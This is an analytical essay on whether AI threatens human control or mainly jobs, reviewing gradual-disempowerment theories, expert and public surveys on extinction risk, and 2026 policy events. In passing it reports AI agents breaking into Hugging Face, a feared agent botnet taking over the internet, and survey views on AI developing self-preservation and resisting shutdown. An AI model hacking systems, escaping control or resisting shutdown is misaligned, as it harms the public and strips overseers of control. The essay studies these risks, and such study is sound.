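In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable, and would not come about anyway, and then to achieve them reliably. On this definition, humans can lose control without AI gaining it, because what matters is whether people can still get what they want. If AI-generated fake evidence swamped the courts, for example, judges could lose the ability to settle cases even though no AI system was settling them instead. Most writers on the subject ask whether people can restrain an AI system.

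Their definition also requires saying who has lost control, and of what. Managers at the payments company Klarna, for example, lost control of the quality of its customer service but not of the company. Klarna reported that its AI assistant did the work of 700 customer-service agents and handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month. The assistant resolved routine queries in under two minutes, compared with an average of eleven for people. But service got much worse in unusual cases, and the chief executive admitted that the cost-cutting had gone too far and promised to hire people again.

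They could reverse the decision because people still knew how to do the work. A country that had stopped training people for most jobs might have no qualified people to hire.

Chin and colleagues think humanity could lose control as such local decisions accumulate, even though many of them are sensible. Keeping a person in charge of each decision may not prevent this. In May 2026, Starbucks in South Korea ran a promotion on the anniversary of a massacre of pro-democracy protesters, with a slogan that many people thought mocked the victims. The company's investigation traced the slogan to an AI tool. Seven people had taken part in a four-stage approval process, and some had signed off without opening the attachments.

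However, this definition is so broad that a broken thermostat counts as a small loss of control. Chin and colleagues can therefore say that AI has already caused losses of control, but those losses are little evidence that a permanent one is coming.

### Power for a few, or for nobody

MacAskill and Moorhouse describe two ways in which most people could lose influence after an intelligence explosion. In one, power passes to a small group. If labour earned a much smaller share of income, most income would go to the owners of capital and land unless the state redistributed it. Other people would find it increasingly hard to regain influence by working. A ruler with a loyal automated army could suppress an uprising, and could keep the army loyal by repeatedly replacing its AI systems with fresh copies.

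In the other, drawn from Kulveit and colleagues, people hand over influence to AI in small steps until no group of humans is in charge. Things people value may then disappear because they no longer help anyone compete.

An unemployed citizen might hardly notice whether power had passed to a few people or to AI, but the two problems need different remedies. MacAskill and Moorhouse want data centres and chip production spread across democratic countries, and many organisations able to use frontier models, to keep power from passing to a few people. That would do little to prevent a gradual handover to AI and could even speed it up, because more organisations would be competing to automate.

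### Accumulative risk

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes another way social harms could lead to catastrophe. Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive risks, in which an abrupt, large-scale event such as a takeover by superintelligence causes extinction or unrecoverable decline, from accumulative risks, in which smaller disruptions weaken society until some trigger causes an unrecoverable collapse.

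She illustrates this with a thought experiment, not a forecast, set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. A basic income has fallen short because of political constraints and corporate resistance to the necessary taxes. AI-generated propaganda and constant surveillance have destroyed trust. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power on three continents, markets crash, riots break out, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

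In Kasirzadeh's account, job losses contribute to the disaster by leaving society less able to absorb a shock, and institutions fall apart. Kulveit and colleagues argue instead that job losses contribute by making people unnecessary, and that institutions may keep working smoothly without serving anyone.

She considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as the rapid spread of COVID-19 and its economic damage showed. Her reply explains how a collapse could become global, but it doesn't explain why the survivors could never rebuild, which would have to be true for the collapse to be an existential catastrophe.

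### Do rights depend on being useful?

Doing useful work is neither necessary nor sufficient for being treated well. Retired people don't work, but in many democracies they are among the voters politicians fear most. Children and people too ill to work also have legal rights. Enslaved people had almost no rights, even though whole economies relied on their work.

Defenders of the argument can reply that retired people live in societies where most adults still work, pay tax and can strike, and that everyone benefits from the institutions this helped to create. The example of slavery also suggests that labour gives people power only when they are free to withhold it. Nobody knows how long rights would last if almost everyone lost that power at once. Laws and moral beliefs often last longer than the conditions that produced them, but a government under pressure may abandon a principle sooner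 if it faces no consequences for doing so.

### The example of oil

Kulveit and colleagues compare an AI-funded government to a rentier state, which gets its income largely from natural resources such as oil. Such a government has less need to tax its citizens, and so less need to bargain with them.

But rentier states vary widely. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969. It put much of the money into a public fund and remained a democracy. Teodoro Obiang had ruled Equatorial Guinea since 1979. When oil money arrived there in the 1990s, most of it benefited a small elite. Political scientists disagree about the general pattern. Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil-rich countries tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, using data back to 1800, found in 2011 that relying more on resources did not generally make countries more authoritarian.

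How a government with oil money treats its people probably depends a lot on the institutions in place when the money arrives, which is a good reason to write the rules for AI wealth early. The oil comparison is less reassuring about what would happen afterwards, because oil states still need people. Norway depends on its citizens' work and taxes, and even a dictator with oil needs human soldiers and clerks. Oil can free a government from needing most people's taxes, but advanced AI might also free it from needing their labour.

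### Could people simply own the AI?

Widespread ownership of the machines would answer part of the argument. People could live on profits instead of wages, and companies would still have to satisfy them as shareholders and customers. But most people own little capital now, so someone would have to give it to them before they lost the power to demand it.

Kulveit and colleagues also cite the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that owning capital may not prevent disempowerment. Shareholders who don't understand a company's decisions can do little to direct it. Their shares also have value only if courts and governments enforce their rights as owners. A public fund would therefore need managers whom citizens could question and dismiss, and records that independent people could check.

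### Is there time to react?

A slow process gives people a chance to organise. This point is central to Jedlička's (2026) criticism of both Kulveit and Kasirzadeh in *Why do we need social singularity?*. He argues that they include feedback that worsens the risks but leave out feedback that would restrain them, so in their accounts society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. He expects conflict, political movements and changes of attitude to alter the course of events or even reverse it.

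Jedlička also expects people to react before the technology arrives. A widespread belief that AI will soon take over could cause upheaval by itself, just as a rumour that a bank is failing can cause the withdrawals that ruin it. He calls such an upheaval a "social singularity". It might produce effective limits on AI, or panic and repression.

His criticism is a fair warning against treating present trends as inevitable, but it is less fair to Kasirzadeh, whose account includes resistance that fails. She describes citizens opposing surveillance and governments responding with more of it.

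Time is also less useful if people lose their means of acting while they wait. In the example above, workers could threaten 7 percent of the government's revenue at the start but only 1 percent at the end, so a strike would have achieved far more in the early years. Each step might also look like an improvement, which makes it hard to say when people should object.

An intelligence explosion would leave even less time. If technology advanced ten times as fast, as MacAskill and Moorhouse think likely, a government elected for four years would face 40 years' worth of new technology before the next election.

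### When jobs and catastrophe belong together

Gradual disempowerment makes losing income harder to separate from losing the power to decide, because people may lose that power by losing their income. But this applies only to some job losses. Employers and governments may stop needing human labour if AI permanently replaces people in most occupations, but they still need it if companies hire fewer junior programmers and the programmers they don't hire find other work.

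Kasirzadeh goes further and calls separating social from existential risks "epistemically unsound", meaning that it is a poor way to understand them. That claim is too strong for job losses. A misaligned AI system could seize control while nearly everyone had a job, and the cyberattack in her scenario could happen in a country with no unemployment.

The connection between job loss and loss of control matters most for the design of income support. A basic income that parliament can cancel next year may pay the same amount as a dividend guaranteed by the constitution, but it leaves people with less power. Policymakers who consider only living standards would treat the two as equal.

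This risk also affects what governments should measure. Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to track human influence directly, and they also want limits on AI's influence and stronger means of human control. The unemployment rate would be a poor guide, because a government could keep everyone busy in subsidised jobs that nobody needed. The share of national income paid as wages and the share of tax revenue raised from wages would be more informative. Governments could also record how many officials, soldiers and police officers would have to cooperate before an unlawful order took effect.

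## What do researchers and the public expect, and which danger worries them more?

Most Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, but far fewer call extinction a high risk. AI researchers worry more about false information, manipulation and inequality than about AI with the wrong goals. Still, about half of them put the chance of extinction or something similarly permanent at 10 percent or more. Both results depend heavily on how pollsters word their questions, and many people who say they fear extinction don't treat AI as a political priority.

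### How likely do researchers think extinction is?

The best-known figures come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024. It published the latest results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 people who had published in 2023 at one of six leading AI research venues. About one in ten replied, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake.

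The main question is how probable it is that AI progress will lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10 percent, and a minority of very high estimates raised the mean to 18.3 percent. Hanania notes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that the 25th and 75th percentile answers were 1 and 25 percent, and concludes that the field can't agree on anything.

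News reports often shorten this result to a 10 percent chance of extinction, but the question also covered disempowerment, so a researcher who feared only disempowerment could answer 30 percent.

The median was 5 percent in 2023, so it doubled in about a year. The mean rose much less. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, gives a 2023 mean of 16.2 percent for the 1,321 researchers who received the same question. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5 to 10 percent when only a few change their minds. Researchers probably became somewhat more worried, but not twice as worried.

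### What a few words can do to the median

AI Impacts randomly assigns researchers different versions of the question. One asks about AI progress in general, and another asks about the same outcome when it results from people's inability to control advanced AI. In 2022, the median answer was 5 percent for the general version and 10 percent for the narrower one.

These answers can't both be right, because any catastrophe caused by a failure of control is also a catastrophe caused by AI. Each researcher saw only one version of the question, so no one gave contradictory answers. Naming a cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine. The difference may also be due to chance, since many answers lay close to the boundary between 5 and 10 percent.

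The 2023 survey had 2,778 participants, and its medians were again 5 or 10 percent, depending on how the question was worded. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) described it as the largest survey of its kind. In the journal version, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart reported that between 38 and 51 percent of respondents, depending on the wording, put the chance at 10 percent or more. In the survey published in 2026, 51 percent of respondents did so across all versions of the question combined.

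Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports a more basic criticism, that asking about extinction in this way encourages people to think of AI as an apocalyptic threat. Respondents could answer zero, and the 2023 answers ranged from 0 to 100 percent. But a researcher who had never considered the question might still feel expected to give a small positive number, and even a casual 1 or 2 percent would be alarming if it were a serious estimate of the chance that everyone dies.

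The low response rate is another problem. People with strong opinions may be more likely to reply, though it isn't clear which opinions this would favour. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about what their field can achieve. AI Impacts thinks employees of frontier AI companies are underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which it drew participants.

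Some employees of those companies have given their own estimates. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance that AI will kill all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). His figure is close to the AI Impacts median but much more pessimistic, because it excludes disempowerment and covers only a decade. SMARTmania reports that in Palisade Research's interviews, which don't cover a representative sample, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10 percent or more, and Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put it at about 50 percent.

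Chatbots don't provide an independent opinion. Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question, and their median answer was 10 percent. The middle 90 percent of the models' answers ranged from 3.5 to 15.8 percent, compared with 0 to 70 percent for the researchers in 2023. About 18 percent of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk thinks the models were probably repeating an average of what people have written, so they may suggest to users a consensus that doesn't exist.

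### When do they expect human-level AI?

AI Impacts also asks researchers when they expect "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In the 2016 survey, researchers gave this a 50 percent chance of happening by 2061. That date moved to 2059 in the 2022 survey, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in December 2024, so the expected wait fell from 45 years to 18.

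Other researchers, asked when machines could take over every occupation, answered 2098, which is 56 years later than the forecast for every task. The gap is very hard to explain, because machines that can do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every job. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts doesn't fully understand it either. Perhaps people think of software when they read "task", and of nurses, judges and priests when they read "occupation". Whatever the reason, we can't infer a forecast about jobs directly from one about machine intelligence.

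The Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions and later checks their accuracy, published newer forecasts for AGI in June 2026. Its definition of AGI requires AI to outperform nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median forecast was 2050 among the experts on its panel and 2047 among superforecasters, who have unusually good forecasting records.

Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree by then that AGI had arrived. The even chance of AGI by 2050 depends on that assumption, so the experts' answers imply an overall chance of roughly 40 percent, half of 80 percent.

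Expected dates are much earlier under a less demanding definition. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person.

| Survey | What the forecast is about | Answer |
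|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | machines do every task better and more cheaply | even chance by 2042 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | machines can take over every occupation | even chance by 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, April and May 2026 | AI outperforms 90% of professionals in all mainly non-physical occupations | 2050 for experts, 2047 for superforecasters, if it happens before 2100 |
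| Cybernews, October 2026 | AI matches a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks | 22% say it exists already, and 24% expect it within two years |

The Cybernews survey had a small sample and came almost two years after the AI Impacts survey, so the definition may not explain the whole difference.

Experts may also underestimate how fast AI will progress. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), which presents the first results from the institute's panel, reported that the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are famous mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. Claude and a mathematician reportedly proved one of them, the Riemann Hypothesis, in November 2026. If the proof holds, most of the panel underestimated AI. But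 the panel's record on mathematics, good or bad, wouldn't guarantee a good forecast about human extinction.

### What worries researchers more?

AI Impacts asked researchers how much concern several scenarios deserved over the next 30 years. The share who answered "substantial" or "extreme" was 83 percent for AI making it easier to spread false information, such as deepfakes, and 77 percent for large-scale manipulation of public opinion. It was between 69 and 72 percent for dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses, for authoritarian governments controlling their populations, and for growing inequality. For powerful AI with badly chosen goals, it was 46 percent.

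Inequality is the scenario closest to the economic fear, and about 50% more researchers worried about it than about misaligned AI. Researchers could choose as many scenarios as they liked, and almost half thought misalignment deserved serious concern, so the figures don't show that they consider it unimportant.

Few researchers name extinction when they have to pick one main concern. Portfolio describes a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3 percent named existential risk in answer to an open question. A researcher who puts that risk at 10 percent could easily be among the other 97 percent if they worry more about something that seems certain.

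In the Cybernews survey, most researchers thought the greatest dangers came from how people might use AI and from its effects on society. But 30 percent found it very plausible, and another 33 percent somewhat plausible, that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Only 8 percent found it not at all plausible. Researchers can find a risk plausible without expecting it, however, and nearly half the same group expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be fairly or very good.

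Surveys of specialists in AI risk have another bias, because few of them study jobs. Of the 272 specialists from universities, companies and governments in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), about 46 percent had expertise in AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones, but only 19 percent in the economic and cultural devaluation of human effort. Such a panel may be well qualified to judge the danger of losing control of AI but less qualified to compare it with the danger to jobs.

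### Why do experts disagree so much?

A person's "p(doom)" is their estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 people with training or experience in machine learning about the beliefs behind their estimates. He found two clusters of opinion. One group saw AI as a controllable tool without goals of its own, which its owners could always switch off. The other saw advanced AI as an agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself, and considered catastrophic risks more important.

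Academics and AI safety researchers in Field's survey disagreed most about the statement "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". On a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement), academics averaged 2.9 and safety researchers 1.3. The two groups were much closer on whether self-preservation would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, averaging 3.4 and 3.7 respectively. Many academics therefore seem to accept that AI might try to avoid shutdown but doubt that it would succeed.

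Field also found that the least worried people knew the least about AI safety. Bostrom's argument about shared intermediate goals is usually called "instrumental convergence." Field's table of results shows that about 63 percent of the experts had never heard of the term or knew only the name, though his abstract gives a conflicting figure. He suggests that better explanations of the basic concepts would help.

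That may be true, but the survey can't show that learning about AI safety makes people worry. People who already worry have more reason to read about it and learn its vocabulary than people who find the idea absurd. The sample also included only about ten safety researchers, mostly from one fellowship in Cambridge, and they knew slightly less than the others about some practical parts of machine learning.

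In the same survey, about 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43 percent thought that people generally overstated those risks. At least a fifth of the sample must have agreed with both statements, so agreement with the first is weak evidence of how likely a respondent thinks a catastrophe is.

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Eleven worked or had worked at frontier AI companies, and nine were at universities. Twenty of the 25 considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

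Most researchers expected AI to progress from coding assistant to independent researcher, but they disagreed about what would happen next. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the frontier AI companies. The company researchers may know more, since they see models before the public does. They may also overestimate their own work, or have joined those companies because they already believed in rapid progress.

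Their most common concerns were the concentration of power and rapid progress out of public view. Seventeen of the 25 expected companies or governments to keep more of the most capable research systems for themselves. One reason was that selling such a system would help competitors, and another was that a company might earn more by using its limited compute for research. Others pointed out that companies need revenue to satisfy their investors. The group was split on whether governments should set "red lines", but nearly everyone wanted more transparency.

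Field and colleagues invited 182 people, some of whom they found by searching for papers on recursive self-improvement, so the 20 out of 25 isn't an estimate of opinion across the field. The interviews also took place before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and before METR found that AI had accelerated research at Anthropic.

### What do Americans expect?

Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports a survey of 3,488 American adults conducted from 22 to 28 June 2026. In it, 71 percent said AI would lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64 percent in 2024. Only 5 percent expected more jobs, 10 percent expected little difference, and 14 percent weren't sure.

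The change was largest among people under 30, of whom 73 percent expected fewer jobs, compared with 61 percent two years earlier. The share of them who were more concerned than excited about AI's growing use in daily life also rose, from 39 percent in 2024 to 55 percent in 2026. Personal experience may explain part of this, since young adults are the group whose employment in occupations exposed to AI has fallen, according to payroll data. But news of such job losses could have had the same effect.

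Respondents to Pew's question would choose "fewer jobs" whether they expected a loss of 1 percent or the end of paid work. The question also doesn't cover whether their own jobs are at risk.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) appeared on 30 September, after weeks of public warnings about AI agents acting on their own. It found that 73 percent of American adults were very concerned (38 percent) or somewhat concerned (35 percent) that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Another 25 percent were not so concerned or not concerned at all.

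In the same poll, 52 percent of people worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33 percent worried more about autonomous AI agents doing so. Many of the 73 percent who are concerned about survival must therefore be thinking mainly of terrorists, criminals or governments rather than a machine takeover.

In an October 2026 ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, 65 percent of Americans saw a high risk of AI causing job losses, while 33 percent saw a high risk of it causing human extinction. NDTV's *Could AI Development Finally Slow Down After Blue Sweep?* (2026) cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 84 percent of voters saw AI as a threat to American workers.

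Job losses are thus the more widely expected danger, by about two to one in the ABC poll. But the danger people most expect may not be the one that worries them most. Someone might think AI is almost certain to eliminate jobs and has only a small chance of killing everyone, yet still worry more about extinction.

The public is more pessimistic about AI than the people who work on it, even though the public expects slower progress. Portfolio reports that the public expected less progress than experts did in 71 percent of the forecasts compared by the Forecasting Research Institute. In a 2025 Pew survey, 56 percent of AI experts but only 17 percent of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over 20 years. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) found less optimism in both groups, with 33 percent of people who work on AI and 10 percent of the public taking a favourable view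 of its long-term impact. These results suggest that people can distrust AI without believing that it will soon be superhuman. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74 percent of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

### Why "concerned", "likely" and "high risk" give different answers

Four polls produced very different figures for what seems to be the same fear. The YouGov figure comes from *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), a SmarterArticles blog post about a survey of 1,770 American adults. The lowest comes from a poll by The Argument, an American magazine.

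| Poll | Date | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | September 2026 | they were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
| YouGov for Yahoo News | October 2025 | AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity | 53% |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos | October 2026 | there was a high risk of extinction | 33% |
| The Argument | May and June 2026 | extinction was likely | 27% |

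The poll results differed by 40 points within a year because the polls asked about different things, not because public opinion swung back and forth. Concern depends on how bad an outcome would be as well as how probable it is, so a person can reasonably be concerned about a 2 percent chance of extinction. "Likely" is supposed to describe probability alone. "High risk" falls between the two, because people may call a small chance of a terrible outcome a high risk.

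An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose 100 people have fixed opinions about the chance of extinction from AI, and all use the same cut-off for each answer. Of these people, 25 put the chance at zero, 20 at 2 percent, 25 at 10 percent, 15 at 30 percent, and 15 at 60 percent.

| Answer | Lowest estimate at which people give it | People who give it |
|---|---|---|
| "I am concerned" | 2% | 75 |
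| "It is at least somewhat likely" | 10% | 55 |
| "There is a high risk" | 30% | 30 |
| "It is more likely than not" | above 50% | 15 |

A journalist could therefore report in a headline that 75 percent of these 100 people are concerned about extinction, or that 15 percent expect it. Their median estimate is 10 percent and their mean is about 16 percent, similar to AI researchers' answers. Poll results that look far apart can come from similar beliefs, though these numbers are made up and don't show that the public and researchers agree.

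Real people don't share exact cut-offs, and many have probably never thought of a number. The word "likely" can't explain all the differences between polls, because YouGov and The Argument both used it and their results differ by 26 points. The form of the question, the answer options and the description of the disaster can also affect the result. Quinnipiac asked whether AI "could potentially threaten" human survival, which is easier to agree with than the claim that AI will destroy humanity.

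The science publication Naked Science and the pollster Russian Field surveyed 1,800 Russian adults online between 3 and 6 November 2026, asking whether fears that AI could escape human control were more justified or more exaggerated. Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026) reports that 18 percent called the fears definitely justified, 41 percent somewhat justified, and 31 percent exaggerated. Worry rose steadily with age, from 49 percent of people under 30 to 68 percent of those over 60.

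The Russian total of 59 percent is close to the 63 percent of Americans in the YouGov poll who thought it likely that AI would become too advanced for people to control. But a fear can be justified even if the event is improbable, so the figures don't show that Russians and Americans see the danger alike. The Russian question was also about losing control of AI, not extinction, and didn't compare that danger with unemployment.

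The safest comparisons come from one poll that uses the same wording for both dangers, or from the same question repeated over time. The ABC/Post/Ipsos result is therefore better evidence about jobs and extinction than a comparison of Pew's 71 percent with Quinnipiac's 73 percent. One of those figures measures an expectation about employment, while the other measures unease about survival.

### Fear without priority

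In The Argument's poll, 27 percent of people thought extinction likely, but only 6 percent put AI among their top two issues. Even if all of that 6 percent thought extinction likely, about three-quarters of the people who thought so left AI out of their top two. Some of the 6 percent presumably chose AI because of jobs, data centres or children's use of chatbots.

This may be because people think extinction is likely but far off, or that politicians can't prevent it. They may also have more urgent worries, such as this month's rent and medical bills. Some may have agreed that extinction was likely because a pollster asked, without having thought about it before or since.

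SmarterArticles makes a similar point, describing people who read a researcher's warning of extinction and then open a chatbot to draft an email. In the YouGov poll, 85 percent of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. But using chatbots is weak evidence that the fear is insincere, because one person who stops gives up something useful and has almost no effect on whether a company builds superintelligence. Many people who worry about climate change still drive to work for similar reasons.

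The Argument conducted its poll in May and June 2026, before the Hugging Face breach in July and the resignations and warnings of September. AI may have risen in people's ranking of issues since then. The later polls can't show whether it has, because they measured how people felt about AI, not how they ranked it against other issues.

Most people want action on both dangers when pollsters don't make them choose. In an AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten Americans said keeping AI under control should be a priority, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. This suggests that most people don't see the two aims as competing, although it is easy to support two good aims in a survey. Governments have limited time and money and would have to make harder choices.

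Quinnipiac came closer to testing a trade-off by asking whether AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 86 percent said they should. Given four options for the pace of development, 47 percent wanted companies to slow down, and 30 percent wanted them to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. They were optimistic about scientific advances but worried about jobs.

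Researchers were much more divided when AI Impacts asked them in December 2024 what pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years. About 34 percent chose a faster pace, 29 percent the current one and 34 percent a slower one. Support for a much slower pace rose from 5 to 9 percent. In the Cybernews survey of October 2026, almost 40 percent of researchers wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. The two surveys used different samples and questions, so the small increase from 34 percent may not be real.

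A worker who expects to be laid off and a researcher who expects humans to lose control of a superintelligence could both support a slowdown, so that support doesn't show which danger people have in mind. To find out which worries voters more, a pollster would have to ask them to divide a fixed budget between policies that each address only one of these dangers, such as wage insurance and limits on training runs.

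## Where do the two fears get mixed, and by whom?

Campaigners, executives, politicians and reporters have often raised both fears together since 2023. Some use one word for several dangers, while others treat one piece of evidence as support for both fears or offer a single remedy. Combining the fears can be reasonable, but it often makes a claim look better supported than it is.

### Two texts from 2023

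The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* in March 2023. The letter lists four questions in a row. The first is about propaganda, and the second is "Should we automate away all the jobs, including the fulfilling ones?" The third is whether to develop nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and the last is "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?"

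The observation that AI systems were becoming "human-competitive at general tasks" introduces all four questions. It bears directly on jobs, because an employer can replace a person with a machine that is no better but cheaper. Losing control of civilisation would also require machines with harmful aims and the means to pursue them. A reader who takes the question about jobs seriously may therefore take the one about control seriously too, without noticing that it needs more evidence.

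The institute asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. A pause might have delayed a dangerous successor, but employers could have kept using GPT-4 to automate work.

In *Pause Artificial Intelligence Research?* (2024), the economist Avi Goldfarb interpreted the letter in economic terms. He listed open questions about productivity, inequality, fake images and market power, but none about a machine escaping control, so his paper largely left out the letter's most alarming question.

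Two months after the letter, another nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety, released a statement that did not mention work. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) presented a single sentence signed by Hinton, Bengio, Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, among others. They wanted "the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes a preamble explaining that the statement was short because, although AI poses a "broad spectrum" of urgent risks, people could find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe ones.

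The centre named only one outcome, and so avoided using the fear of job losses to gain support. But it didn't specify a cause. People could sign without believing that machines would escape control, because a terrorist could use an obedient AI system to design a virus. The press release also went further than the statement. Its headline put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", although the signatories had compared the priority of the dangers, not their size.

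### September 2026

On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont said in a statement that the leaders of AI companies admitted their technology was "escaping their control". He and Representative Greg Casar of Texas were planning a bill to ban artificial superintelligence.

Five days later, Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic and accused the company and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" by pursuing superintelligence. Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, also warned of deaths rather than job losses, writing that there was a more than 10 percent chance that AI "could kill all humans" within the next decade.

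The reporting brought up jobs. CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* introduced the subject by saying that some experts thought superintelligence could threaten "jobs, national security and even humanity itself". The article then covered loss of control, the concentration of power and forecasts of when superintelligence might arrive, but did not mention jobs again. Readers could easily have thought that Coxon and Hubinger had made a case about employment.

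On 12 September, Amodei (2026) named both dangers in one sentence of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, listing loss of control of AI, its misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and "serious economic disruption". But he said two developments had convinced him to slow down, and neither was about jobs. One was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The other was the attack on Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That would be an economic disaster caused by loss of control rather than by automation.

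Amodei proposed three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside AI companies. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress. Governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian states. He also thought a slower pace would give the public more time to debate how to use AI, which could help with jobs too.

Altman and Musk backed him, but Trump did not. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the newsletter writer Alberto says Trump replied that "whoever wins AI wins", implying that the real danger was losing the race. The Bulgarian outlet Standart reports that Trump dismissed warnings of an AI apocalypse as a hoax, and that Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, called such scenarios irresponsible and unscientific.

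Trump and Huang were rejecting predictions of catastrophe. Even if they were right, AI could still eliminate jobs. But when campaigners list both dangers together, dismissing one can sound like dismissing the other.

### The White House accord and the new name

On 29 September, Trump and six technology executives, including Huang and Amodei, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes it as a one-page voluntary agreement with four layers of checks. Companies should have internal controls, a team that tests those controls, an independent outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the other three.

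The accord's controls cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), companies must also ensure that their models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". The accord therefore names misuse and unintended hacking but only implies the fear of losing control. None of its four layers concerns employment.

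The same day, Trump signed an executive order replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reports that federal agencies must write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in official communications, websites, reports and policy documents. They don't have to revise old regulations or contracts. A week earlier, Trump had told the United Nations that the word "artificial" made the technology "sound fake". On 8 October, according to News' *Trump calls users of term artificial intelligence the enemy* (2026), he wrote that the White House considered anyone still using the old term "THE ENEMY".

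Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* reports that Trump wanted to improve AI's image during a backlash over electricity prices and lost jobs. The order's wording fits that aim, saying that current systems do "much more than imitate or automate" parts of human intelligence and "amplify human ingenuity". But while playing down automation, Trump chose the name "Super Intelligence", which researchers use for machines that might end human control.

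### Wang's post and Amodei's second essay

In late November, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "Superintelligence is arriving." Common Dreams, a progressive news site, explained that he wasn't using the word as Trump's new name for AI.

Wang warned that people could lose control of AI that improves itself. He also argued that the industry should not accept a "handover" of society to AI and should give all humans "greater agency and empowerment". He did not mention unemployment in the passages Common Dreams quotes, but he thought AI could soon contribute more than people in nearly every field, "vastly outperforming the best humans". If that happened, many people in those fields would probably lose their jobs.

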